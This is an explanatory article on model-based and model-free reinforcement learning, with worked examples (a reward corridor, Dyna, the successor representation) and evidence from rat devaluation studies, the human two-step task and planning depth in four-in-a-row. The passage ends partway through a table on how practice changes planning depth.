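# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning in human-like agents, and what each predicts about long-horizon planning

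## Policies, value functions and world models

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well from rewards and penalties. The agent may be a program that plays Go, a robot, an animal or a person. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings a higher total, without being shown the right action. The methods fall into two broad families. A model-free agent relies on values and habits built up from past reward. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to decide what to do. People appear to do both, and so do many AI systems. The difference matters most for long plans, where the reward arrives many steps after the first action that helped to earn it.

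The lecture slides *Model-Based RL* compare a learned policy to reflexes and habits, a learned value function to emotion and intuition, and a learned world model to thinking. The comparisons are loose but useful for introducing the formal terms.

### The formal terms

A state, s, is the situation the agent is in, and an action, a, is one of the things it can do there. Reward, r, is a number the agent receives that measures how good or bad the latest outcome was. A chess program typically gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. In an animal or a person, primary reward comes from innate drives (food, pain, approval), not from learned predictions of such things.

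A good move often costs something now and pays later. The agent therefore aims at the return, G, which adds up all future rewards but counts the later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step and r₂ is the reward for the step after that. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

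The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A value function, V(s), estimates the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. A related function, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A world model takes in a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is usually easier to learn than the next state, because it adds only one number to the prediction.

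True values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γ v(s′)]

In this equation, v(s) is the true value of state s under the policy π, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r. The sum Σ runs over every combination of action, next state and reward. The value of a state is therefore the average, weighted by probability, of the reward for leaving it plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent with a world model has an estimate of p and can use it to solve the equation, while an agent without one has to learn the values by trial and error.

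### A corridor with a reward at the end

In a simple example, an agent starts in room A of a corridor and always walks forward through rooms B, C and D. Leaving D ends the walk and brings a reward of 10; every other step brings 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and all the agent's value estimates start at 0.

A model-free agent can learn the values by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step it makes this correction:

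V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace with". V(s) is the estimate for the room the agent has just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s′) is the estimate for the room it has entered. The part in square brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update. If α = 1, the agent closes the whole gap, so the new estimate is r + γ V(s′).

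On the first pass, the agent gets no reward for leaving A, B or C, and the rooms it enters still have a value of 0, so no values change until it leaves D and sets V(D) to 10. On the second pass, leaving C still brings no reward, but it leads to D, which now has a value of 10, so V(C) becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. On each further pass, the reward affects the value of one room further back.

| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) |
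|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

A learning rate of 1 makes the TD agent look better than it usually would. At the more usual rate of 0.1, its estimate for D would be only 1 after the first pass.

An agent that builds a world model needs only one pass through the corridor. By the end, it has recorded that A leads to B, B to C, C to D, and D to the exit with a reward of 10. It can then calculate, without walking the corridor again, that A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. The corridor is an easy case for this agent too, because nothing in it is random and one look at each step is enough. Where the same action can lead to different places, the agent has to count how often each outcome follows before it can trust its predictions.

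### Taking the reward away

Values start to matter when the agent has a choice. Suppose a side door opens off A, leaving through it gives a reward of 5 and ends the walk, and both agents have tried it once. The model-free agent now needs a value for each action, because it cannot choose between them from V(A) alone. It stores Q(A, walk) = 7.29 and Q(A, door) = 5. Both agents prefer to walk. Q-learning, the standard rule for learning these action values, is the TD update with Q in place of V, and it assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next state.

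Suppose we now remove the reward and place each agent in D once, so that it steps out and gets nothing. The model-based agent changes a single entry in its model, the reward for leaving D, from 10 to 0. Back in A, it recalculates, finds that walking is worth 0 and takes the door, without first having to walk the whole corridor unrewarded.

The one-step TD agent has also learned that D is worth 0. But its stored value for walking on from A is still 7.29, so it walks on. That walk corrects its estimate for C, a second corrects B, and a third corrects A. On its fourth visit to A, it takes the door.

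Psychologists have run much the same test on animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, fed the rats pellets, and made some of them ill with lithium chloride. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the rats that had been ill pressed it less from the start, even though pressing had never made them ill. Adams later compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The illness sharply reduced pressing in the first group and had little effect on the second. The usual interpretation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats with less training worked out what pressing would bring, while those with more training pressed out of habit.

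### How replay and longer returns narrow the gap

One-step TD with no memory is about the weakest model-free learner there is, and two standard additions make up much of the lost ground.

The first is the multi-step return. The agent waits n steps instead of one and uses r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ V(sₙ), where sₙ is the state it has reached. With n = 4, the update for A includes the reward of 10 directly, so A's value reaches 7.29 after one pass. With n = 2, this takes two passes.

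The second is replay, in which the agent keeps a buffer of its past steps, each recording the state, action, reward and next state, and repeats the TD update on them between walks. After the first pass V(D) is 10, so replaying the steps out of C, B and A in that order sets V(C) to 9, V(B) to 8.1 and V(A) to 7.29 without another walk. When the reward disappears, replay also passes the drop in V(D) back to the earlier states, provided the new record of D has replaced the old one. If both stay in the buffer, some of the updates pull V(D) back up to 10.

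| Agent | Passes before A is worth 7.29 | Wasted walks after the reward goes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 4 | 3 |
| Two-step TD | 2 | 2 |
| Four-step TD | 1 | 1 |
| One-step TD with replay in backwards order, newest records only | 1 | 0 |
| Planning with a world model | 1 | 0 |

Replay matches the planner here because the buffer is close to being a model itself. Moerland and colleagues describe it as a table of raw transition data and call the line between the two approaches thin. But a buffer contains only steps the agent has taken, whereas a learned model can generalise. If the model has learned that a step moves the agent by one room, it can predict the result of walking backwards from C, which the agent has never tried.

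In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) examine how far the advantage of a model extends beyond toy corridors, for problems small enough to list every state in a table. They consider three sources of data: a simulator that the agent can query at will, its own live experience, and a fixed set of old records. In all three, model-based methods can learn from as little data as any method could, even when data are very scarce. Standard versions of Q-learning need more data in some conditions. Model-based methods need more memory and computation, however, and whether a better model-free method could match their data efficiency without these is an open problem. Chen and colleagues also stress that an agent with a learned model can often apply it to a new task without collecting any new data. The agent in the corridor came close to this, since it had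 to step out of D once to find the reward gone but could reuse everything else in its model.

### Three ways to use a world model

So far the model-based agent has calculated in A, at the moment of choice. In this decision-time planning, the agent predicts and compares the consequences of its possible actions before it picks one. It can also use the model earlier, between choices or during training, to improve its policy or value function, and then act without lookahead. Researchers call this background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) broadly describes planning as extra computation that improves behaviour without extra contact with the environment, which covers both kinds.

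The classic background planner is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. After every real step, its simplest version, Dyna-Q, makes an ordinary Q-learning update and records in its model the reward and next state that the action led to. Then it repeats the following process n times. It randomly picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, gets the predicted reward and next state from the model, and uses them to make another Q-learning update. *Meta-Gradient Search Control* (2024) contrasts Dyna with the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo uses its model to evaluate and select moves, while Dyna learns from its model's output as if it were real experience.

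In the corridor, a Dyna agent that has made one pass needs three imagined updates, for C, B and A in that order. Since it draws at random from the four steps it knows, this takes about twelve draws on average. Experiments show the same benefit from imagined updates on a larger scale. *Model-Based RL* describes a maze of 47 states in which every agent first took about 1,700 steps to find the goal. After that, agents that made more imagined updates per real step improved much faster, and the agent that made none was by far the slowest, even though the experimenters had tuned the settings in its favour. Agents can learn faster still by choosing their updates well. Prioritised sweeping works backwards from whichever state has just changed in value, and it often finds the best route through such mazes 5 to 10 times faster.

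A decision-time planner is slower because it computes afresh at every choice, but with an accurate model it adapts at once. A Dyna agent chooses quickly by looking up a stored number, but that number is only as current as its last round of imagined updates. If the agent returns to A before it has had time for enough of them, it will walk down the empty corridor like the TD agent. This trade-off once divided research by type of problem. According to *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022), researchers developed decision-time planning for problems such as board games, where the rules are known and there is time to think, and background planning for problems such as video games, where the rules are unknown and the agent must respond fast. The division faded once agents could learn good models from experience alone. MuZero learns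 its own model and searches it before each move, while Dreamer trains its policy on imagined experience.

An agent can also combine background planning with decision-time planning. When it looks ahead, it has to estimate the value of states that its model predicts, and these may differ from any state it has visited. A value function trained only on real states can estimate these values poorly. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) recommends training the value function on predicted states as well, which is background planning meant to help decision-time planning. The paper's experiments support the combination, though the size of the benefit depends partly on how accurate the model is.

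### How far ahead an agent can look

An agent with a world model can still need a value function, and most model-based agents learn one. Moerland and colleagues define model-based reinforcement learning as using a model, which the agent may learn or its designers may supply, and learning a value function or policy that covers all states. AlphaZero meets this definition because it learns values and a policy for chess, although its designers gave it the rules. A program that learns a model and plans with it but discards the results does not meet the definition.

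In practice, lookahead has to stop somewhere, and planning depth is the number of steps an agent looks ahead before it relies on a value estimate. Game programs have combined search with an evaluation function in this way since the 1950s. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the combination to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. With a good value function, a shallow search can produce behaviour that looks far-sighted. In the corridor, an agent in A with a planning depth of two can see as far as C, so it calculates 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × V(C). If it has already learned that C is worth 9, the answer is 7.29, exactly what a full search would give. If V(C) is still 0, the answer is 0 and the agent takes the side door.

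Discounting also limits the horizon, and a better model does not remove that limit. Suppose the original reward of 10 is back in place but at the end of a longer corridor. With γ = 0.9, if it is six steps further away than the reward at the door, it is worth 5.31 and the agent still prefers it. One step more and it is worth 4.78, so even an agent with a perfect model takes the door. At fifty steps it is worth about 0.05, whereas with γ = 0.99 it would still be worth about 6. The horizon is measured in steps, and designers choose what a step is. A step can be a muscle twitch or a decision about which city to drive to, so a discount of 0.9 per step could mean a horizon of under a second or of several years.

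### Policies without values, and the actor-critic design

Some model-free agents learn only a policy and store no values. An agent of this kind runs a whole episode, adds up the return, and makes the actions it took more likely if the return was high. In the corridor, after enough tries at each option, it would come to choose walking more often than the door, without storing a value for B or C. The method's weakness is that a single total at the end does not show which of the many actions were responsible for it.

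The actor-critic design deals with that by combining the two. The actor proposes actions or plans, and the critic, a value function, scores them. The critic's TD error, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the agent expected, trains both parts. On the second pass down the corridor, the step from C to D brings no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the actor becomes more inclined to take that step. Later, when V(A) has reached 7.29, trying the exit through the side door gives an error of 5 − 7.29 = −2.29, so the actor becomes less inclined to repeat it, even though it brought a reward of 5.

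Brains seem to contain a signal like the TD error. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to press a lever for apple juice. At first many of the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the light that signaled the juice and hardly responded to the juice itself, and when expected juice failed to come, their activity fell below its resting level. The TD error changes in the same way during learning. The match is imperfect, since the simplest TD account wrongly predicts the response to juice that arrives early, but it is the main reason many neuroscientists take the actor-critic design seriously as a rough model of how animals learn.

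### Human-like agents

A human-like agent here means one that learns a world model and a value function during its own lifetime and chooses between thoughts and plans by the value it assigns them. AlphaZero does not qualify because it was given the rules. Dyna-Q comes closer, since it learns both a model and values, but it chooses only between actions. In a human-like agent, the value function also scores ideas the agent is only considering, such as a route it might take or a career it might follow. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain has this form, calls the score valence.

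Three questions arise about such an agent. The first is where its multi-step plans come from, since it can reach the end of the corridor through a deep search, a shallow search backed by good value estimates, or a well-trained habit. The second is what keeps it following a plan whose reward is far away, given that it may never have calculated what the plan is worth. The third is how it behaves once it is capable, particularly whether it pursues reward itself or the things it has learned to value through reward. Experiments on people and on AI systems mainly address the first question, while answers to the other two rely more on argument.

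## The two-step choice task in people

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson tested their rats using outcome devaluation, the traditional way to tell a plan from a habit. Psychologists have since tightened the method. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the standard form. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats one of the flavours. The rat then gets both levers back, but neither delivers any food.

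A rat that predicts what each lever will bring should now prefer the lever for the flavour it still likes, while one that relies on stored values should press both equally, because both have always been rewarded. Having two levers helps separate this preference from a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both. Food is withheld during the test because a rat that received a pellet it now disliked could learn directly that the lever had become less rewarding.

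The test also works with fullness in place of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the experimenters let mice fill up on one flavour of a liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had previously worked for than after filling up on a different one.

Adams found that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but rats can also be insensitive after very little training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were sensitive after 16 sessions and insensitive after 31, but they were also insensitive after only two or eight. The overtrained rats reliably told their own lever from an unfamiliar one, while those trained for only two or eight sessions did not. An animal can therefore be insensitive to devaluation because it has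 not yet learned what the lever does, and the experiments on people have the same ambiguity.

### The task and a worked trial

Devaluation usually gives one measurement per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that works like a small devaluation test on every trial. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, a person chose between two symbols. The choice led to one of two coloured screens, where the person chose between two more options and either won money or did not.

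Symbol A led to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B did the reverse. These probabilities stayed fixed, but each of the four options on the coloured screens had its own probability of paying out, which drifted at random between 25% and 75%. The experimenters told people that each symbol led mainly to one screen, but left them to find out which.

Model-based and model-free learning predict different choices after a rare transition. Suppose all values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and a win counts as 1. The person chooses A, reaches blue through a rare transition, picks an option there and wins. The value of that option rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. A model-free learner that credits the first choice with the win updates A in the same way, also to 0.75. The value of B is still 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

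A model-based learner uses the win to revise its estimate of the blue screen, where the best option is now worth 0.75. The best option on pink is still worth 0.5. It then weights the screens by how often each symbol leads to them:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, a symbol that has never brought it a reward, because B is more likely to lead back to blue.

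After a common transition, a win makes both kinds of learner more likely to repeat their first choice. Daw and colleagues therefore sorted the trials by win or loss and by common or rare transition, and measured how often people repeated their first choice after each of the four kinds. A purely model-free group would repeat it more after any win. A purely model-based group would repeat it more after a win that followed a common transition and less after a win that followed a rare one. People showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat the choice overall, but the effect depended on the transition. Of the 17 participants, 14 clearly showed the model-free pattern and 10 the model-based pattern, including 7 who showed both.

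Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture to each person's choices, in which a weight, w, sets how much the model-based values count. The median was 0.39, and the middle half of the group lay between 0.29 and 0.59. In the worked trial, a learner with the median weight would still repeat A:

| Learner | Value of A | Value of B | Favoured next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.5 | A |
| Model-based | 0.575 | 0.675 | B |
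| Mixture, w = 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.57 | A |

The model-free learner in the table credits A with the full win. A one-step TD learner would leave A at 0.5 on this trial, because the option on blue was still worth only 0.5 when the learner arrived there. A's value would rise only on a later visit. Daw and colleagues let a second number, λ, vary from 0 (one-step TD) to 1 (full credit). The median was 0.57, which would take A to about 0.64.

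### Prediction errors and dopamine

In the scanner, the signal in the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, mixed model-based and model-free values. People whose choices showed more planning tended to have more of the model-based kind in the signal. This mixture was less expected, because the region was supposed to carry the TD error of a purely model-free learner. In that case its activity should not have depended on which symbol led where, even in people whose choices did.

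Daw and colleagues suggest that the two systems may share a critic. In an actor-critic design, errors in model-based predictions could train the actor, which would then store the planner's choices and carry them out later without planning again. Dyna does something similar with imagined experience. The evidence for a link with dopamine is indirect because the scanner measured blood oxygen, which in the striatum also reflects cortical input and local activity. The model-based part of the signal may therefore not come from dopamine neurons.

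Drug studies test dopamine's role more directly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, cites evidence that dopamine precursors, which the brain converts into dopamine, influence the balance between the two strategies in the two-step task. This counts against the idea that the balance has nothing to do with dopamine, but it doesn't show which strategy dopamine affects. The weight w measures the influence of planning relative to habit, so a drug could raise it by strengthening planning or by weakening habit.

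Devaluation experiments in rats tie dopamine to habit more closely, though the relationship is more complicated than more dopamine producing more habit. Repeated doses of amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, make rats form habits sooner. Two drugs that block dopamine receptors, α-flupenthixol and SCH23390, reverse this effect, but a third, eticlopride, appears to strengthen it.

*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) describes a growing body of findings that the two systems interact during learning, and researchers have moved away from the idea that they interact only when a person chooses. Kuperwajs and colleagues add that people may simulate outcomes when a reward arrives, or while resting between trials. In the worked trial, someone who wins might realise that B usually leads to blue and immediately raise B's stored value. On the next trial, they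 could choose B by looking up that value. Their choice would count as model-based even though they did not look ahead when making it.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues built two agents that could produce the planner's pattern without ever looking ahead. One uses the result of the last trial as a cue and keeps separate values for A and B after each of four results: a win on pink, a loss on pink, a win on blue and a loss on blue. It eventually learns by trial and error that B is rewarded more often after a win on blue. In the worked trial it would switch to B, as the planner does, without predicting where B leads.

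The other agent keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently yielding good rewards and follows a fixed rule from that estimate to a symbol. Both agents would start choosing wrongly if the experimenter swapped the symbols' destinations. A planner that noticed the swap could reverse its choices at once, whereas these agents would have to learn new rules.

Small changes to the task can make a model-free learner look like a planner. Akam and colleagues simulated a simplified version with 80/20 transitions and one option per screen, where one screen paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped occasionally. A learner that ignored transitions still seemed to take them into account. When it already favours the better symbol, its wins tend to follow common transitions and its losses rare ones. It then repeats that symbol because of this existing preference, but the standard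 analysis attributes the repetition to the latest trial. Adding a term for whether the choice was correct fixes this error. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise show that small changes to the design can make purely model-free agents produce the model-based pattern.

These results are a bigger problem for animal experiments than for the original human one. An animal may do the task for thousands of trials, which gives it time to discover a rule such as "after a win on blue, choose B". Daw's participants did 201 trials after hearing how the task worked, and Akam and colleagues accept that people in that position do plan. They also point out that such rules might replace planning after long practice, making the behaviour closer to a habit.

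### Planning that looks like habit

Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparent habit comes from people planning with a wrong model of the task. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an informal account of the work, some effects of reward in an earlier experiment were negative, which neither model-based nor model-free learning could explain. The experimenters suspected that people had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions, the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

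A poster with the same title, by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), gives the fitted weights. Forty-five people played one of two versions of the task, with a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship and the same probabilities as the original.

| Version | People | Median weight on model-based values |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, original | 17 | 0.39 |
| Later replication with abstract instructions | 206 | 0.27 |
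| Magic carpet and spaceship stories | 45 | 0.76 and 0.79 |

The poster also shows how a pure planner can look like a mixture of planning and habit. One simulated agent learns more from common transitions (learning rate 0.8) than from rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they regarded rare transitions as flukes. All values again start at 0.5. If the agent chooses A and wins by the common route, it then values A at 0.78 and B at 0.62, so A leads by 0.16. If it wins by the rare route, B leads by only 0.04. With equal learning rates, the two leads would be the same size and would cancel out. Here A's lead is larger, so averaged over both routes, a win makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice. In the standard analysis, that counts as evidence of habit, although the agent has no model-free values for its first choice.

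It is still unclear how much of the human data this explains. When researchers in Madrid gave the magic carpet version to 59 students, with the same improved instructions, they again found a mixture of model-based and model-free choices. Leaving out the students who failed any comprehension question made little difference. In another group, the options stayed in fixed positions on the screen and the simple effect of winning was somewhat stronger, perhaps because people could link a symbol to a particular hand movement.

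A planner can also look habitual by choosing a whole sequence of actions at once. Someone might decide on "left, then left" and press both keys without attending to the screen in between. If the sequence wins, they repeat it regardless of which screen they passed through, as a model-free learner would. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, noticed that this resemblance depends on the all-or-nothing payoff, because every win ends at the same picture of money and so gives no clue to the route. When they replaced that payoff with scores from −5 to 5, their simulated sequence-planner no longer looked model-free. In two experiments, people still showed the model-free pattern for single actions, along with clear signs of choosing whole sequences. This is good evidence that sequences alone cannot explain the habit-like choices, although it does not rule out every misunderstanding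 of the task.

People can also have a good model and make little use of it. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found mouse movements suggesting that people knew a task's structure even when their choices did not reflect it (*Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*). A low weight on model-based values may therefore mean that someone has no model, has a wrong one, or has a correct one and is not using it.

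That matters because psychiatrists use the weight to measure differences between people. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, combined five sets of two-step data covering 4,990 people. Those who scored higher on compulsivity and intrusive thoughts planned less. This link held in every set, but it accounted for little more than 1% of the variation between people, so it is of little use for judging an individual. The weight alone is also not enough to tell whether more compulsive people rely on habit or build poorer models.

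Two findings from 2015 give further reason not to equate the model-free part of the two-step score with habit in the older sense. Gillan and colleagues found that this part of the score did not correlate with the strength of people's habits in a devaluation test. Economides and colleagues found that longer training on the two-step task made people more model-based, whereas long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. The two-step task provides strong evidence that people use what they know about transitions, but much weaker evidence about how much of the rest is habit. The 39% figure describes one group under one set of instructions.

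### When planning is worth the effort

If planning takes effort, people should plan when doing so earns more reward. In the original task, planning earns little extra. Akam and colleagues tuned a model-free and a model-based agent to do as well as possible, and the agents won on 55.8% and 55.7% of trials, respectively, compared with 50% for random choice. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, varied the agents' settings widely and found no setting at which more planning brought noticeably more reward.

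One reason is that each symbol leads to the wrong screen 30% of the time. Even if the best option on one screen won 75% of the time and the best on the other won 25%, choosing the right symbol would raise the chance of winning by only (0.7 − 0.3) × 50 = 20 percentage points. The gap between the screens is usually much smaller. If the four chances of winning are spread evenly over their range, choosing the better symbol raises the chance of winning by about 5 points on average, and a person has to estimate those drifting chances from single wins and losses. In the experiment reported in *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making* (2023), people picked the better symbol on 50.2% of trials, no better than chance, although their choices showed both model-free and model-based patterns.

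Planning earns more reward in other designs. In the simplified version that Akam and colleagues simulated, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%. Kool and colleagues designed a task in which planning earned more, and people planned more in it than in the original task, without being told to. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy in this way, and conclude that the demands of the environment guide the balance between model-based and model-free control.

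Psychologists have several theories of arbitration, the choice between strategies. In an early one, Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of scarce data, so it should dominate at first, while stored values become reliable after long experience in a stable world. That would explain why overtrained rats keep pressing the lever. In the two-step task, the chances of winning never stop changing, so the balance should stay roughly constant, and Daw and colleagues saw no drift towards habit.

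*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) focuses on the time deliberation takes. Deliberating delays the next reward, so it is worthwhile only when it is likely enough to change the choice. After long training, an animal's stored values seem settled and further thought seems pointless, so the animal stops deliberating and keeps pressing the lever even if the food has since become poisonous.

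Other theories do not treat arbitration as a choice between two complete systems. In the plan-until-habit scheme, which Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, an agent looks ahead to some depth and uses stored values for everything beyond it. Time pressure makes the search shallower, and with practice the agent relies more on the stored values. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) starts from compression. Its agent has a simple default policy and a more capable control policy, and is trained to maximise reward minus a penalty for the complexity of the default and for every departure from it. The default comes to contain the agent's most common behaviour, and the control policy overrides it when the reward justifies the penalty. After the agent had learned to walk to either of two goals on cue, removing the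 control policy made it ignore the cue and always walk to the goal it had visited more often. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex make similar mistakes, heading for familiar places when told to go somewhere new.

The original two-step task is an odd case for any theory in which people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits. Planning earned nothing extra there, so even slight effort should have led people to rely on habit, yet most of them planned to some extent. They may not have known that planning wasn't helping, because a couple of hundred wins and losses are too noisy to show this and everyday life gives people good reason to expect planning to help.

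### The successor representation

An agent can also store part of a plan. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state in future, counting later visits for less, if it behaves as usual. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward available there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward for a visit to s′. In the corridor from the previous section, with a discount of 0.9, an agent in room A expects 1 visit to A, 0.9 to B, 0.81 to C and 0.729 to D. Leaving D brings a reward of 10, so A is worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. The agent can learn M by TD learning, using visits in place of rewards.

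When the reward at D disappears, the agent changes one entry in R, and the value of A drops to 0 at once. A planner adapts just as fast, but it has to simulate each step down the corridor, and this agent does not. The agent adapts more slowly than a planner when the reward stays and the route changes. Suppose a new wall beyond C sends the agent out of the building before it can reach D. After one encounter with the wall, a planner changes one transition in its model and recalculates. This agent's table still lists 0.729 visits to D from A, so it keeps setting off down the corridor until experience corrects the table.

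In two sets of experiments, people adjusted well to changes in rewards but less well to changes in the sequence of events. A purely model-free learner would struggle with both changes, while a full planner would handle both, so some human behavior seems to fall between the two.

Devaluation and the two-step task are not well suited to detecting the successor representation, this intermediate strategy, because both change what outcomes are worth without changing where actions lead. A successor representation handles that kind of change well. An agent that had stored "A leads mostly to pink, B mostly to blue" could look like a planner on trial after trial. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change where the actions lead.

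### From two choices to long plans

The two-step task isolates one component of planning, the use of known transitions to carry credit from an outcome back to an action. It requires very little planning depth. On the coloured screens, the standard model-based learner uses the same values learned from past wins as the model-free learner. It makes a prediction only at the first choice and looks only one step ahead, so in the previous section's terms it has a planning depth of one.

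In the two-step task, a person who can look ten steps ahead could get the same score as a person who can look only one step ahead. The task also puts little pressure on people to be selective, because two choices between two options make only four possible sequences. Ten such choices make 1,024, so people have to decide which sequences to consider at all. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a longer task in which the best route required people to accept a large loss before a gain. People explored several branches, dropped the unpromising ones and broke the problem into smaller parts, which a two-step task would not have shown.

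The rewards also come within seconds, so the task cannot show what keeps a person working on a plan whose reward is months away. Skill in one kind of planning may not carry over to another. Partly for this reason, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) tested people with brain damage on both the two-step task and four-in-a-row, a board game with far more moves to consider.

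## People looking ahead in four-in-a-row

To plan perfectly, a person would have to consider every possible sequence of actions. With K options at each of N steps, there are Kᴺ sequences. A chess position offers about thirty moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million. Thinking thirty times faster would let a person look only one move further ahead.

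People therefore have to choose which sequences to examine and when to stop. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied how they do this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using four-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so thinking ahead helps. The game is still simple enough for researchers to model each person's moves, which they have struggled to do in chess.

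### A model of the search

The model combines a value function, which scores a position without looking ahead, with a search through possible continuations. The value function counts patterns such as two adjacent pieces with room to become four, or three pieces in a line with the remaining square empty. It multiplies each count by a weight, then adds the results for the player and subtracts those for the opponent. Pieces near the centre also count for more.

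The search is best-first, so it always extends the line of play that currently looks best. In one example, black has two candidate moves, which the value function scores at 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the 2.3 move and considers three replies by white. It assumes white will choose the reply worst for black, which lowers the move's value to 0.3, so the model extends the 1.8 move next. After each round it has a fixed chance of stopping. It also discards moves that score well below the best one, so it can miss a win that starts with a low-scoring move.

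The model imitates human mistakes by adding random noise to its scores and leaving out some patterns on each move, as a person might overlook them when their attention lapses.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to the moves of 40 people who played one another. It correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held out of the fitting, far more than random guessing would. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that good predictions depended on the value function, the search and the lapses of attention. The model also partly predicted how long people took to move (a correlation of 0.35) and, in a separate group of ten, which squares they looked at (0.54). These correlations are moderate, but they are evidence that people do search, because the researchers fitted the model only to moves.

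### Planning depth, practice and time

Researchers can't observe planning depth directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it by fitting the model to a person's moves. They then ran the fitted model on a large set of positions and measured the average length of the line of play it scored highest. This length includes both players' moves, so a depth of five covers three of the person's own moves and two replies.

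Estimates of individuals' planning depth were mostly between 4 and 6, which is higher than people reported themselves or earlier studies found. The later moves in a plan this deep are only loosely worked out, because noise builds up along each branch. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stops then gives lower depths. The changes in depth are more trustworthy than the depths themselves, because the effect of practice persisted under a range of stopping rules.

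The table gives the changes implied by the fitted trends. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, which are calculated from wins, losses and draws. On the usual scale, a player who gains 90 points should score about 63% against their former self.

| Comparison | People | Change in planning depth | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to fifth practice session | 30 | +1.0 | about +90 |
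| First 20 to last 20 of 100 games on a phone app | 1,000 | +0.9 | about +90 |
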